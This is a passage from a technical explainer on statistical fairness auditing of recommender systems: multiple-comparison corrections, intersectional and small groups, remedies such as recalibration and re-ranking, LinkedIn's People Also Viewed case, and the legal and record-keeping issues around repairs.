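An auditor can also keep all the pairs and tighten the test for each. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false flag, but with 1,653 pairs it makes each test very strict. Often it is enough to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. This rate is 1 minus the precision of the auditor's own flags.

The standard method for controlling it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

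1. Choose the false-flag rate, here 5%.
2. Sort the p-values of all m comparisons from smallest to largest.
3. Give the p-value in position k a cutoff of k × 0.05 / m.
4. Find the last position where the p-value is at or below its cutoff.
5. Flag the comparison in that position and all those before it.

Applied to the six pairs, with the p-values for a gap of zero, the procedure gives:

| Position | Pair | p-value | Cutoff | Flag? |
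|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B | < 0.001 | 0.008 | yes |
| 2 | A–C | < 0.001 | 0.017 | yes |
| 3 | A–D | 0.005 | 0.025 | yes |
| 4 | B–C | 0.044 | 0.033 | no |
| 5 | B–D | 0.051 | 0.042 | no |
| 6 | C–D | 0.27 | 0.050 | no |

Three pairs are flagged. B–C is not, although it would have been significant if tested alone. The cutoffs limit the share of false flags because chance alone puts, on average, at most about 6 × 0.025 = 0.15 false results below the third cutoff, which is 5% of the three flagged pairs. A pair can also be flagged when its p-value misses its own cutoff, if a later-ranked pair meets its cutoff. For example, if B–C and B–D both had p-values of 0.040, the one in fifth place would meet its cutoff of 0.042, so the one in fourth place would be flagged too.

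A pair that survives the procedure probably has a real gap, but that gap may still be within the tolerance. A–B survives with a gap of 0.020, while B–D does not with a gap of 0.045, because the auditor has far more data on A and B. The procedure flags no pair when it is run on the p-values that test whether each gap exceeds the tolerance, the smallest of which is 0.26.

The result also depends on which comparisons the auditor includes. If a company added 30 comparisons between well-matched groups, none with a small p-value, the cutoff for the third-smallest p-value would fall to 0.004 and the A–D pair would no longer be flagged. The auditor should therefore fix the list of groups at the same time as the tolerance.

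### Flagging and certifying with the bootstrap

Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they guard against it more strictly. They require all certificates to be correct at once with 90% or 95% probability, but for flags they only limit the false discovery rate.

For certificates, the auditor measures how much each group's distance from the reference changes from its original value in each resample. The auditor scales each change by the amount typical for a group of that size and keeps only the largest scaled change across all groups. The 95th percentile of these largest changes sets the margin for every group. Because the margin covers the worst error among them, all the bounds hold simultaneously. The method also accounts for overlap between groups.

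Very small groups are unstable under resampling, so the method widens their margins further. In the paper's experiments, this applies to groups with less than 1% of the records. Group D, with 0.7% of users, would get a margin about 1.7 times wider than its size alone requires. In small audits, the bounds can also hold less often than intended. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held 84% of the time with 100 records and about 90% with 1,600.

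To flag groups, the auditor uses the resamples only to estimate each group's standard error, then calculates a p-value against the tolerance and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In tests on census data, the false discovery rate was at most 4.5%, below the 10% limit. The rate was this low because few groups are exactly at the tolerance, where false flags are most likely.

The COMPAS audit covered 6,781 defendants, grouped by race, sex and age. The paper gives the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. The tolerance was 5 percentage points from the average defendant, and the false discovery rate was 10%. On false positive rates, the method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, including young Black defendants, so the best-known racial disparity in COMPAS is also largely an age disparity. On precision, it flagged three groups for falling more than 5 points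 below average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so all three flags may come from one problem among young white women.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, the earlier of the two 2026 papers by Tang and colleagues, keeps this framework but calculates the p-values without resampling. It reweights records in the same way as their tolerance test. To certify several groups at once, it measures how far the weights must move from equality to make every group's disparity zero simultaneously, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group.

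The method is clearly more accurate and faster than the bootstrap with two groups, but its advantage shrinks as the number of groups grows. With 2,000 records and ten groups, its 95% confidence regions contained the true values 94% of the time, compared with 93% for the bootstrap, and 2,000 simulated audits took 16 minutes instead of 23. A faster version, which measures the distance between weights by squared differences, has an exact formula and finished in about a second, but its regions contained the true values only 91% of the time. With 8,000 records, both versions reached about 95%.

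The evidence on flagging is thinner because the simulation had only two groups, which is limited evidence of how the method would perform in an audit of 58. With a tolerance of 0.05, false flags stayed below 2%, against a limit of 5%, and the method found 76% of the disparities when their true sizes were 0.125 and 0.375.

On COMPAS, with a tolerance of 1 point, the method flagged Black men under 25 for having higher precision than white defendants. Compared with the overall average, it flagged women under 25 and white defendants over 45 for lower precision. The two comparisons flagged no group in common, partly because they used different references and partly because the researchers looked for higher precision in one and lower precision in the other. The second comparison did not flag women as a whole, whom Cherian and Candès flagged at 5 points, even though 1 point is a stricter tolerance.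 The later audit may have tested a different set of groups or set a tighter limit on false flags.

### Pairs that share a group

The guarantees behind these methods don't fully cover an all-pairs audit. The proof by Cherian and Candès requires a known reference. It also requires either that groups don't overlap or that every outcome is yes or no. Per-user precision is a fraction, so the proof applies to it only when groups don't overlap. Both papers by Tang and colleagues, including the tolerance paper, also prove control of false flags only for groups that don't overlap.

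The pairs violate these conditions because each group appears in several pairs. The measured gaps A–D and B–D depend on the same 120 members of D, and their errors have a correlation of 0.98, so the two tests provide almost the same evidence. A shared group can also push two gaps in opposite directions. If B's measured precision is too high by chance, A–B looks smaller and B–C looks larger. The usual proof that Benjamini–Hochberg works for related tests covers only errors that tend to move together.

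Benjamini and the statistician Daniel Yekutieli gave a version that holds for any kind of dependence. It divides the false-flag rate by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For six pairs the sum is 2.45, so the 5% becomes 2%, and the same three pairs are still flagged. For 1,653 pairs the sum is about 8, and the 5% becomes 0.6%.

The bootstrap wastes less information, because the auditor can apply the idea behind the certificates directly to pairs:

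1. Resample the users of each group.
2. Calculate all six gaps from the same resample, so that D's luck affects every pair that includes D.
3. Divide each gap's movement by its standard error, and keep the largest.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and use the 95th percentile as the multiplier for every interval.

In the running example, the multiplier rises from 1.96 for a single pair to about 2.5. The interval for A–B is then 0.010 to 0.030 and the interval for B–C is −0.004 to 0.040, so both pairs are still safely within the tolerance. The interval for A–D is 0.008 to 0.122. The four pairs that were undecided when tested alone remain undecided.

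### Groups defined by several characteristics

Single-characteristic tables can miss large disparities. In this invented example, the four groups are of equal size:

| Precision | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 40 and over | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| All ages | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Separate audits of a job recommender by sex and by age can both find no gap even when younger women and older men get a third fewer useful vacancies than everyone else. Groups defined by two or more characteristics are called intersectional groups, and only a table that combines the characteristics shows how well the recommender serves each one.

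Combining characteristics quickly produces more groups than an auditor can study. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a European example with three yes/no characteristics, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. Before counting age, these make 2,592 groups and about 3.4 million pairs. If the 17,020 users of the running example were spread evenly among the groups, each would have fewer than seven members.

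Searching this many groups takes computing time as well as data. FAIRREC, the testing tool of Guo and colleagues, avoids checking every group by using a search method modelled on flocks of birds. Each "particle" stands for one group, such as 30-year-old male doctors. One swarm of particles looks for the best-served group and another for the worst-served. The particles start where most users are, then move towards the most extreme groups their swarm has found. On a Last.fm data set with 260,000 users in 53,058 groups, FAIRREC took about 35 minutes, compared with about four and a half hours for a full search. Over four data sets, it found gaps about 95% as large as those from the full search.

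The search found much larger gaps than audits of a single characteristic did. For one model tested on the film-rating site MovieLens, the researchers scored from 0 to 1 how well it ranked films a user liked above films the user didn't.

| Characteristics combined | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.0021 |
| Sex and age | 0.0324 |
| Sex, age and occupation | 0.2537 |

The figures are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that considering more characteristics reveals more serious unfairness, because the largest measured gap would grow in a fair system too. The conclusion may still be true. A group's average always lies between the averages of its subgroups, so splitting groups can never narrow the largest gap unless the auditor discards some subgroups. The 6,040 users in the test form 294 possible groups, averaging about 20 users each. If 294 groups of 20 users had identical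 true precision and the spread in the running example, the expected largest measured gap would be about 0.32. When a rival method skipped groups with fewer than about 1% of users, the gap for the same model dropped from 0.254 to 0.068. The smaller groups contain either the worst unfairness or the most noise, and an auditor can't tell which from a gap reported without a margin of error.

An auditor can search for extreme groups in a random half of the users, then test those groups on the other half, where the selection doesn't bias the results. Cherian and Candès recommend such a split when the collection of possible groups is infinite. Each step uses only half the data, so tests of the smallest groups will often be inconclusive.

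### Groups too small to flag

One response to noisy small groups is to make the rule more lenient for them. Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed such a rule in 2018, which limits

(group's share of the data) × (distance from the overall average)

The weighting makes reliable estimates possible because a tiny group can no longer dominate the result. Himmelreich and colleagues object that it removes protection from the people who most need it. If the limit is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the data can't trigger a violation, whatever happens to its members. In the running example, where average precision is 0.290, even a group with 3% of users and no hits would pass. Group C, with 5% of users, would fail only if its precision fell below about 0.10.

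The rule also gives a company a reason to keep few records on minorities. Suppose a model is right 15% of the time for a group and 85% of the time overall. If the group supplies 1% of the data, the model's unfairness score is 0.007 and it passes. If the company collects more records and the group's share reaches 2%, the score becomes 0.014 and the model fails, although it performs no worse. When the researchers added more records from a small group to benchmark data sets, the score rose for every group in two of the four sets they report and for most groups in the other two.

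They propose testing each group against the same minimum precision instead of comparing groups with each other. An audit of 58 groups would then need 58 tests, and non-transitivity would no longer matter. The result would depend on the burden of proof. An "optimist" assumes that the system meets the minimum until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" assumes that it doesn't until the data show that it does. For D, the lower and upper limits on precision are 0.198 and 0.272, so with a minimum of 0.25 the optimist passes D and the pessimist fails it.

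Neither rule solves the problem for very small groups. The optimistic rule can hardly ever flag them, and the researchers admit that this may discourage collecting data. In their tests on 18 benchmark data sets, the optimistic score usually rose as the data grew, but they also trained the model on the extra records, which probably improved it. The pessimistic rule flags small groups too readily. A group of ten users would need a measured precision of at least 0.38 to show that its true precision reaches 0.25, so the rule would normally flag such a group even if the system served it as well as group A.

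The easiest and riskiest way to try to get more information about a small group is to merge it with a larger one. C and D together have a precision of 0.259, which is 0.041 below A's, so the merged group passes and D's shortfall disappears from the report. Partial pooling is a gentler method that moves each group's estimate towards the average of the groups in proportion to its noise. With the corrected variance from earlier, D's estimate rises from 0.235 to 0.251, and its gap from A shrinks to 0.049, just inside the tolerance. The new estimate may be better than the raw figure, but it depends heavily on a variance estimated from only four groups. Partial pooling also makes a small group that is served unusually badly look better served than it is.

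Collecting data from more people avoids these assumptions. Unlimited lists for the same 120 members of D would lower the standard error only from 0.023 to about 0.019, because most of the variation is between people. Testing several pairs also raises the number of people required. An 80% chance of certifying the A–D gap requires 2,070 members of D without correction and about 4,100 with a Bonferroni correction for six pairs.

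If the additional users needed for a verdict don't exist or can't be reached, the auditor should report the group as undetermined. *KAISEN* marks groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and doesn't treat a non-significant result as evidence of no disparity. Reporting a group as undetermined keeps it visible, and Lum and colleagues warn that deleting small groups may marginalise them further. A company may be tempted to leave a group undetermined indefinitely, so the auditor should also state how many more users a verdict would take and when the group will be tested again.

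## What happens after a pair of groups is flagged

In the running example, the simple rule flags groups A and D, whose precisions are 0.065 apart. An operator who changed the ranking that afternoon would be acting on the records of 120 people, without knowing why the gap exists or even whether it does. A more careful operator takes these steps:

1. Run the audit again on fresh data.
2. Check the outcome labels, the group labels and the group sizes.
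3. Look for the cause.
4. Choose a remedy that fits the cause.
5. Test the remedy, and look for harm to anyone it affects.
6. After launch, measure the gap again with the original metric, reference and tolerance.
7. Record the decision, the reasons for it and the person who answers for it.

An investigation doesn't have to end in a repair. "No action" and "undetermined" are legitimate endings if the operator records the evidence for them.

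### From the flag to a cause

Pairs exceed the tolerance partly by chance, so a flagged gap tends to be smaller when it is measured again. The fresh data should include new people, because more lists for the same 120 members of D would add little information. With another 120 members, the standard error of the gap would fall from 0.023 to 0.016.

Checking the labels takes comparatively little work. The operator can ask a random sample of users from each group to rate complete recommendation lists, and can check inferred group labels against those of people who have stated their group.

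The cause of a gap is often easier to establish than the gap itself. Suppose, as before, that the recommender's precision is 0.22 for new users and 0.32 for established ones, and that 20% of A's members are new, against 85% of D's. The estimate of the gap between the groups relies on only 120 people in D. But A alone has 2,000 new users and 8,000 established ones, enough to measure the difference of 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.006. The operator can therefore be sure that precision is lower for new users while still being unsure how low it is for D.

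The remedy depends on the cause. If a short questionnaire at sign-up raised precision for new users from 0.22 to 0.28, A's precision would rise to 0.312 and D's to 0.286, which would narrow the gap to 0.026 without making anyone worse off. The site wouldn't need to know anyone's group to do this. VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm* describes a similar change to People You May Know, LinkedIn's tool for suggesting connections. After internal audits, the company adjusted the tool to help members with fewer connections, who aren't a protected group.

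"No action" is the right outcome if the gap disappears once the labels are corrected. It can also be right when the cause is outside the recommender, such as a town with only four nursing vacancies, but the operator should then record the shortfall as real. "Undetermined" is right when the group is too small to judge. The operator can still adopt a remedy like the questionnaire, which is worth having whatever D's true precision is.

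### People Also Viewed

LinkedIn has published a detailed account of one investigation, into People Also Viewed, a panel on a member's profile page that recommends other members' profiles. The test compares groups of recommended members for predictive parity, meaning equal outcomes at equal scores. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues found that the model under-predicted outcomes for women, so the panel was ranking them too low.

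The team looked for the cause before choosing a remedy, using tools that included a tree of cohorts. To build such a tree, an analyst splits the records by whichever characteristic best separates cases the model predicts well from cases it predicts badly, then splits each part again the same way. On a job site, the first split might be between candidates with short and long profiles, and the next, among the short profiles, between recent graduates and everyone else. If most of the error is in one branch, the analyst knows which records to inspect and what data might be missing. If the error is spread evenly across the branches, no single cohort explains it.

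Trying several remedies on past data was also a way of testing explanations:

| Version of the model | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|
| Original | 13.3% |
| With added features | 13.1% |
| With gender as a feature | 2.8% |
| With gender-based recalibration | 0% |

The added features barely narrowed the gap, which is evidence against a lack of ordinary profile information as the cause. Including each member's gender as an input removed about four fifths of the gap. So the relation between the features and the outcome differed for women and men, and the model could not capture that difference well from its other inputs.

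The 0% for recalibration is to be expected. The method replaces each score with the success rate that people of that gender and score had, so the gap has to be close to zero on similar data. Past data also contain outcomes only for profiles that the old ranking showed, so only a live test can establish whether the repair works on lists it has rearranged.

In the online test, members took about 2% more actions on profiles. The gain is small, but it was measured on real members, whereas the gain of almost 1% for InstaJobs was simulated. A gain is also what one would expect if the old model had been passing over women whose profiles people wanted to see.

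More exposure can bring unwanted attention, so the team checked whether members accepted the invitations that followed, replied to messages or reported problems. If women had been getting more unwanted contact, acceptance and replies should have fallen and reports should have risen. According to the appendix, reports on pairs in which the recommended member was a man rose by 11.6%. Reports are usually rare, so that percentage can mislead without the counts. A rise from 86 reports to 96, for example, is 11.6%, and chance would often produce a difference of that size. The same percentage with ten times as many reports would be much stronger evidence of a problem.

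Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues also caution that interference may affect these comparisons. An online experiment assumes that what happens to one group of members doesn't affect the other, but members of a social network contact each other. Suppose a test shows 5% of viewers a new panel that makes them send women 10% more invitations. Each woman's total rises by only 0.5%, too little to overload anyone. After a full launch it would rise by 10%, and women might start to ignore invitations. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence about harm after launch, and the operator has to repeat the checks once everybody has the new version.

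The paper gives no numerical tolerance for the gap, so readers can tell that 13.3% was too much for LinkedIn but not what it would have accepted. With a tolerance of 5%, using gender as a feature would have been enough, but with a tolerance of 2%, only recalibration would have passed.

### Recalibration on a small score table

Recalibration is a simple algorithm, and a table of scores is enough to carry it out. Suppose that a job site recommends candidates to recruiters, that a hit is an invitation to interview, and that the site normally shows everyone with a score of at least 0.3. For a trial period, it shows all 1,400 candidates:

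| Score | Men | Men invited | Women | Women invited | Women's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 400 | 120 (30%) | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 300 | 120 (40%) | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 (50%) | 0 | – | – |

The steps are:

1. For each group and each score, calculate the share of people who succeeded.
2. Replace the score with that share. Men's scores stay the same here, and women's rise by 0.1.
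3. For a score between two rows, interpolate. A woman with 0.26 is six tenths of the way from 0.2 to 0.3, so her new score is 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.36.
4. Sort or select candidates by their new scores.

With a single row per group, every woman would get 0.3625 and every man 0.35, which is right on average but wouldn't distinguish candidates within a group. With too many rows, most would hold only a few people and have success rates of 0% or 100%. DiCiccio and colleagues avoid rows at the first step by estimating the success rate at each score from everyone with a similar score, giving closer scores more weight. When data are scarce, they recommend Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. It needs fewer records but can be inaccurate if the true relation between score and success rate has another shape.

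If the ranking score combines several predictions, engineers recalibrate each one using all the predictions and the person's group together. The combined score then satisfies predictive parity whatever weights the company gives the predictions, even if it changes them later. This method needs more data, because the number of combinations of predicted values grows quickly with the number of predictions.

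After recalibration, a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of an invitation for both women and men, but a gap in average precision appears. Before the repair, the site showed 400 men and 400 women, and recruiters invited 170 of each, so both groups had a precision of 0.425. After it, the site shows all 800 women and recruiters invite 290 of them, so women's precision drops to 0.3625 and the gap becomes 0.0625. An audit of average precision with a tolerance of 0.05 would pass the biased site and flag the repaired one. Recalibration gives a score the same meaning in both groups, but the groups can still have different numbers of people at each score, so the operator should check a repair by comparing outcomes at the same score or at the margin.

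DiCiccio and colleagues propose measuring a repair's effect by how many decisions it changes, or how many places each group moves on its lists. Here, the share of women shown rises from 50% to 100%. On lists that contain only women, the same recalibration would not change anyone's position.

Recalibrating scores by the recipient's group can't close the A–D gap. If the site raised every score it computes for members of D by the same rule, each member's vacancies would stay in the same order, and the page would show the same ten. A remedy for D has to change which vacancies rank highest, which takes better information about D's members or a model that uses it better.

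### Other remedies

An operator who finds a gap like the one in the table could change the cutoffs instead of the scores. Lowering the women's cutoff to 0.2 gives exactly the same list as recalibration. Raising the men's cutoff to 0.4 also makes the bar equal, with different consequences:

| | Men shown | Women shown | Lowest chance, men | Lowest chance, women | Invitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
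| Original rule | 400 | 400 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 340 |
| Women's cutoff lowered to 0.2 | 400 | 800 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 460 |
| Men's cutoff raised to 0.4 | 300 | 400 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 310 |

Raising a cutoff is technically easier than lowering one, because the site already has results for people above the current cutoff but must guess about those below it, whom recruiters have never seen. A straight line through the women's results at 0.3 and 0.4 predicts a success rate of 30% at 0.2, which is right in this example only because the model's error is the same at every score. DiCiccio and colleagues treat such predictions as only suggestive. They advise either adjusting the cutoff in small steps, with a new test after each, or lowering it temporarily to measure the actual success rate.

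Reserved exploration traffic makes that temporary trial permanent. The site gives a small share of its places, such as the 5% of sessions in LinkedIn's proposal, to people it would otherwise leave out. Estimating the success rate of women with a score of 0.2 to within about 0.05 takes about 320 of them. If the model underrated these women and their true chance is 0.3, the same as that of the borderline men they replace, the site loses no invitations. If their true chance is 0.2, as the model predicted, the site loses about 32 invitations and can leave the cutoff alone. The exploratory candidates need positions comparable to everyone else's, or recruiters will overlook them and the results will seem to confirm the low scores.

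Re-ranking sets each group's share of the list directly. Behzad and colleagues set out the method LinkedIn described for its recruiter search. If a group makes up a share p of the candidates found, it must hold p × k of the top k places, rounded down or up, for every k. Women are 57% of the candidates in the score table, so a list of ten would include five or six women.

The method never compares men's scores with women's, so it can't correct a model that underrates women. If the site filled 350 places in proportion, it would show 150 men, all with a chance of 0.5, and 200 women, half with a chance of 0.4. It would leave out 50 men with a chance of 0.5. The groups would have equal exposure, but the site would accept a lower chance for women than for men. The method is sure to meet its targets only with three groups or fewer, so it offers no guarantee for the four groups in the running example.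 The groups also can't overlap, so the method can't balance sex and age separately at the same time.

Better data is the least contentious remedy, but People Also Viewed shows that it can fail. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), a team mostly from LinkedIn, compared the alternatives more widely in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*. They tested nearly 400 variations on ten data sets, with two common types of model, and measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group. They sorted the methods by when each needs to know people's groups: never, only for tuning the model, for training and tuning, or at every stage including scoring.

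Methods that never used group labels did little better than a model tuned for accuracy alone. Recalibration that applied one correction to everybody mostly helped the largest group, which seldom has the worst error. Methods that used group labels even when scoring had the lowest error on seven of the ten data sets with boosted decision trees and on eight with neural networks. Overall accuracy hardly varied between remedies, so improving fairness required little loss of accuracy. Boosted trees had both lower worst-group error and higher accuracy than neural networks on the six census data sets, where the two were compared most closely.

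Hsu and colleagues also devised a compromise that uses group labels in training but not in scoring:

training objective = ordinary prediction error + γ × calibration error of the worst-calibrated group

A larger γ makes training focus more on whichever group the model currently serves worst. For neural networks, this approach did better on seven of the ten data sets than any method that used less group data. It did poorly on small data sets such as COMPAS. None of the ten tests involved a recommender, where a model's own choices determine which outcomes it later learns from, so the results only suggest what is worth trying on one.

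### Using group labels in the repair

The most effective remedies for People Also Viewed treated members differently by gender. A member ranked lower as a result could reasonably object that this is discrimination and that a fair system would ignore gender.

Ignoring protected attributes doesn't make a system neutral. LinkedIn's job-matching algorithms left out name, age, gender and race, yet MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that they still picked up behaviour that differs between men and women. Men were more likely to apply for jobs beyond their experience, while women tended to apply only when their qualifications matched, and the algorithm adjusted its recommendations to women's disadvantage. Recalibration also gives nobody a bonus. In the score table, a woman's score moves from 0.2 to 0.3 because women with a score of 0.2 get invitations 30% of the time. DiCiccio and colleagues make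 the same point about separate cutoffs, which apply one standard to scores that mean different things in different groups.

The reply is stronger as an ethical argument than as a legal one. Since 1991, Title VII, the American employment discrimination statute, has prohibited adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin when selecting or referring candidates. It has no exception for adjustments that make scores more accurate. It is unsettled whether a recommender's score is an "employment related test" and how the law applies to the companies that build these systems. In a case against Workday, a maker of hiring software, which Behzad and colleagues cite as ongoing, a federal court ruled in 2024 that such a company could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its software. People Also Viewed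 doesn't select anyone for a job, so the statute is less likely to apply to it than to a tool for recruiters.

The timing of a repair affects its legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had acted unlawfully when it threw out a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable. The Court added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. By analogy, improving the training data or the training objective before deployment is legally safer than changing scores by group afterwards. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court confirmed that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard when they sue, so a man displaced by a recalibrated ranking could bring a claim on the same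 terms as a woman. In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel objected to rules that press employers to take race into account, which adds to the risk of any repair that uses race.

European law is more open to using the data. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. Data protection law doesn't give sex and age the same special protection, so the rules for processing them are less strict. But permission to process data doesn't authorise unequal treatment. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums where statistics supported the difference. An operator therefore can't assume that accuracy is a sufficient defence.

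In 2023, Hsu and colleagues described the legality of collecting and using group data in models as ambiguous, even for auditing, and later American developments haven't made it clearer. They suggest finding out how much a team can do with each level of access to group data before asking for more. For the A–D gap, the questionnaire needs no group labels outside the audit. For People Also Viewed, working without gender data left nearly the whole gap in place. LinkedIn discards its race estimates after each measurement, so it can detect a gap by race but can't recalibrate individual scores by race without abandoning the privacy design.

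### Closing a gap the wrong way

An operator under pressure to clear a flag has easier options than fixing the system. If the groups are people who receive recommendations, it can make the best-served group's lists worse. If they are people being recommended, it can show fewer of them. The repaired job site in the score table has a precision gap of 0.0625, which it could remove by showing only women whose new score is at least 0.4. That would restore the old list and drop the 400 women the repair added.

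Two groups can also have equal precision when one of them is rarely shown. If the site showed only 40 of the 800 women and recruiters invited 17 of them, women's precision would be 0.425, the same as men's. But the site would never show 273 other women whom recruiters would have invited.

As a defence, the operator can publish every group's precision before and after each repair, the number of people shown, and the share of likely successes that the site found, estimated from exploration traffic. In the last example that share is 6% for women and 81% for men. When the groups receive recommendations, the operator can also commit in advance to rejecting any remedy that lowers another group's precision. When people are competing for places, some lose positions whenever others gain them, so the test is whether the newcomers do at least as well as those they replace. Repairs don't always reduce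 relevance, and *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* concludes that correcting some kinds of bias can improve fairness and usefulness together.

Side effects can also appear in groups that nobody thought to compare. Saint-Jacques, who led some of LinkedIn's work on this, told Fortune (2020) that even changing a page's background colour or the way people reset a password can affect some users differently from others. *Responsible Design through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, 2020) describes how LinkedIn used the Atkinson index to measure such effects in thousands of online experiments. The index is zero when everyone has the same outcome and rises with inequality. In one version, it equals 1 minus the geometric mean of the outcomes divided by their ordinary mean. If half of a site's members get 5 useful contacts and half get 15, the mean is 10, the geometric mean is 8.66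 and the index is 0.13. The index needs no group labels, so it can catch harm that an audit by sex or race would miss. It can't replace that audit, because overall inequality can fall while one small group does worse.

### The record and its owner

A flag that nobody owns tends to come back unchanged in the next audit. The owner should be a named person who can change the product, which rules out most auditors. For the pair A–D, the entry might read:

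| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flag | gap 0.065, tolerance 0.05, 90% interval 0.027 to 0.103 |
| Verdict | undetermined: D has 120 members, and a verdict needs about 2,070 |
| Likely cause | precision 0.22 for new users, 0.32 for established ones |
| Decision | sign-up questionnaire for all new users |
| Rejected | merging C and D; lowering A's precision |
| Owner | head of job recommendations |
| Next test | three months after launch, then with each yearly audit |

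The later tests matter because retraining the model on the outcomes of its own recommendations can undo a repair. According to *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, little research has examined whether improvements last under repeated exposure in recommenders built on language models.

Some of the record can be kept automatically. *FAIRGate* (2026) proposes a system in which an AI agent chooses among predefined fairness policies for each recommendation list, but the repaired list goes out only if it passes fixed checks on relevance, feasibility and other properties. A log stores each policy choice, repair, check result and decision to abstain. Logging abstentions is also a good idea when people make the decisions, since abstentions are the easiest to forget. Data Council's *Building Responsible and Trustworthy Generative AI Products* (2024), a LinkedIn company presentation,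 lists systematic model documentation and accountability as part of LinkedIn's AI governance.

Other companies have responded publicly to flags about exposure. When Twitter users complained in 2020 that its automatic photo previews favoured white faces, the company ran tests, reported differences of 4% in favour of white people over Black people and 8% in favour of women over men, and moved away from automatic cropping. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements, Meta agreed to bring the mix of people who saw an ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. By the end of 2023, the difference was to be at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and for 81% by estimated race, with an outside reviewer checking compliance. Neither case concerned precision, but Meta's settlement set a published tolerance, a deadline and an independent check, and the account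 of People Also Viewed includes none of these.

LinkedIn faced a more public flag in November 2025. Hinchliffe (2025) reported in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* that women were changing their names (from "Lucy" to "Luke", for instance), photos or profile gender to see whether more people saw their posts. Some reported up to 700% more impressions, according to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?*. These experiments are poor evidence about the algorithm, since posts vary widely in reach and people who found no difference had less reason to announce it.

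Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, replied that changing gender on a profile "does not affect how your content appears in search or feed" (Business Report, 2025). The company had tested some of the posts and found that gender did not influence their distribution. Jain also described two ongoing internal tests. One checks whether the feed systematically ranks any group lower, and the other checks whether it shows women more irrelevant items than men. The second test compares precision between groups of recipients.

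The reply doesn't address the possibility that members themselves react less to women's posts. If so, an accurate model would learn to predict this even without data on gender. The reply also covers only search and the feed, so it doesn't show whether LinkedIn still recalibrates People Also Viewed by gender.
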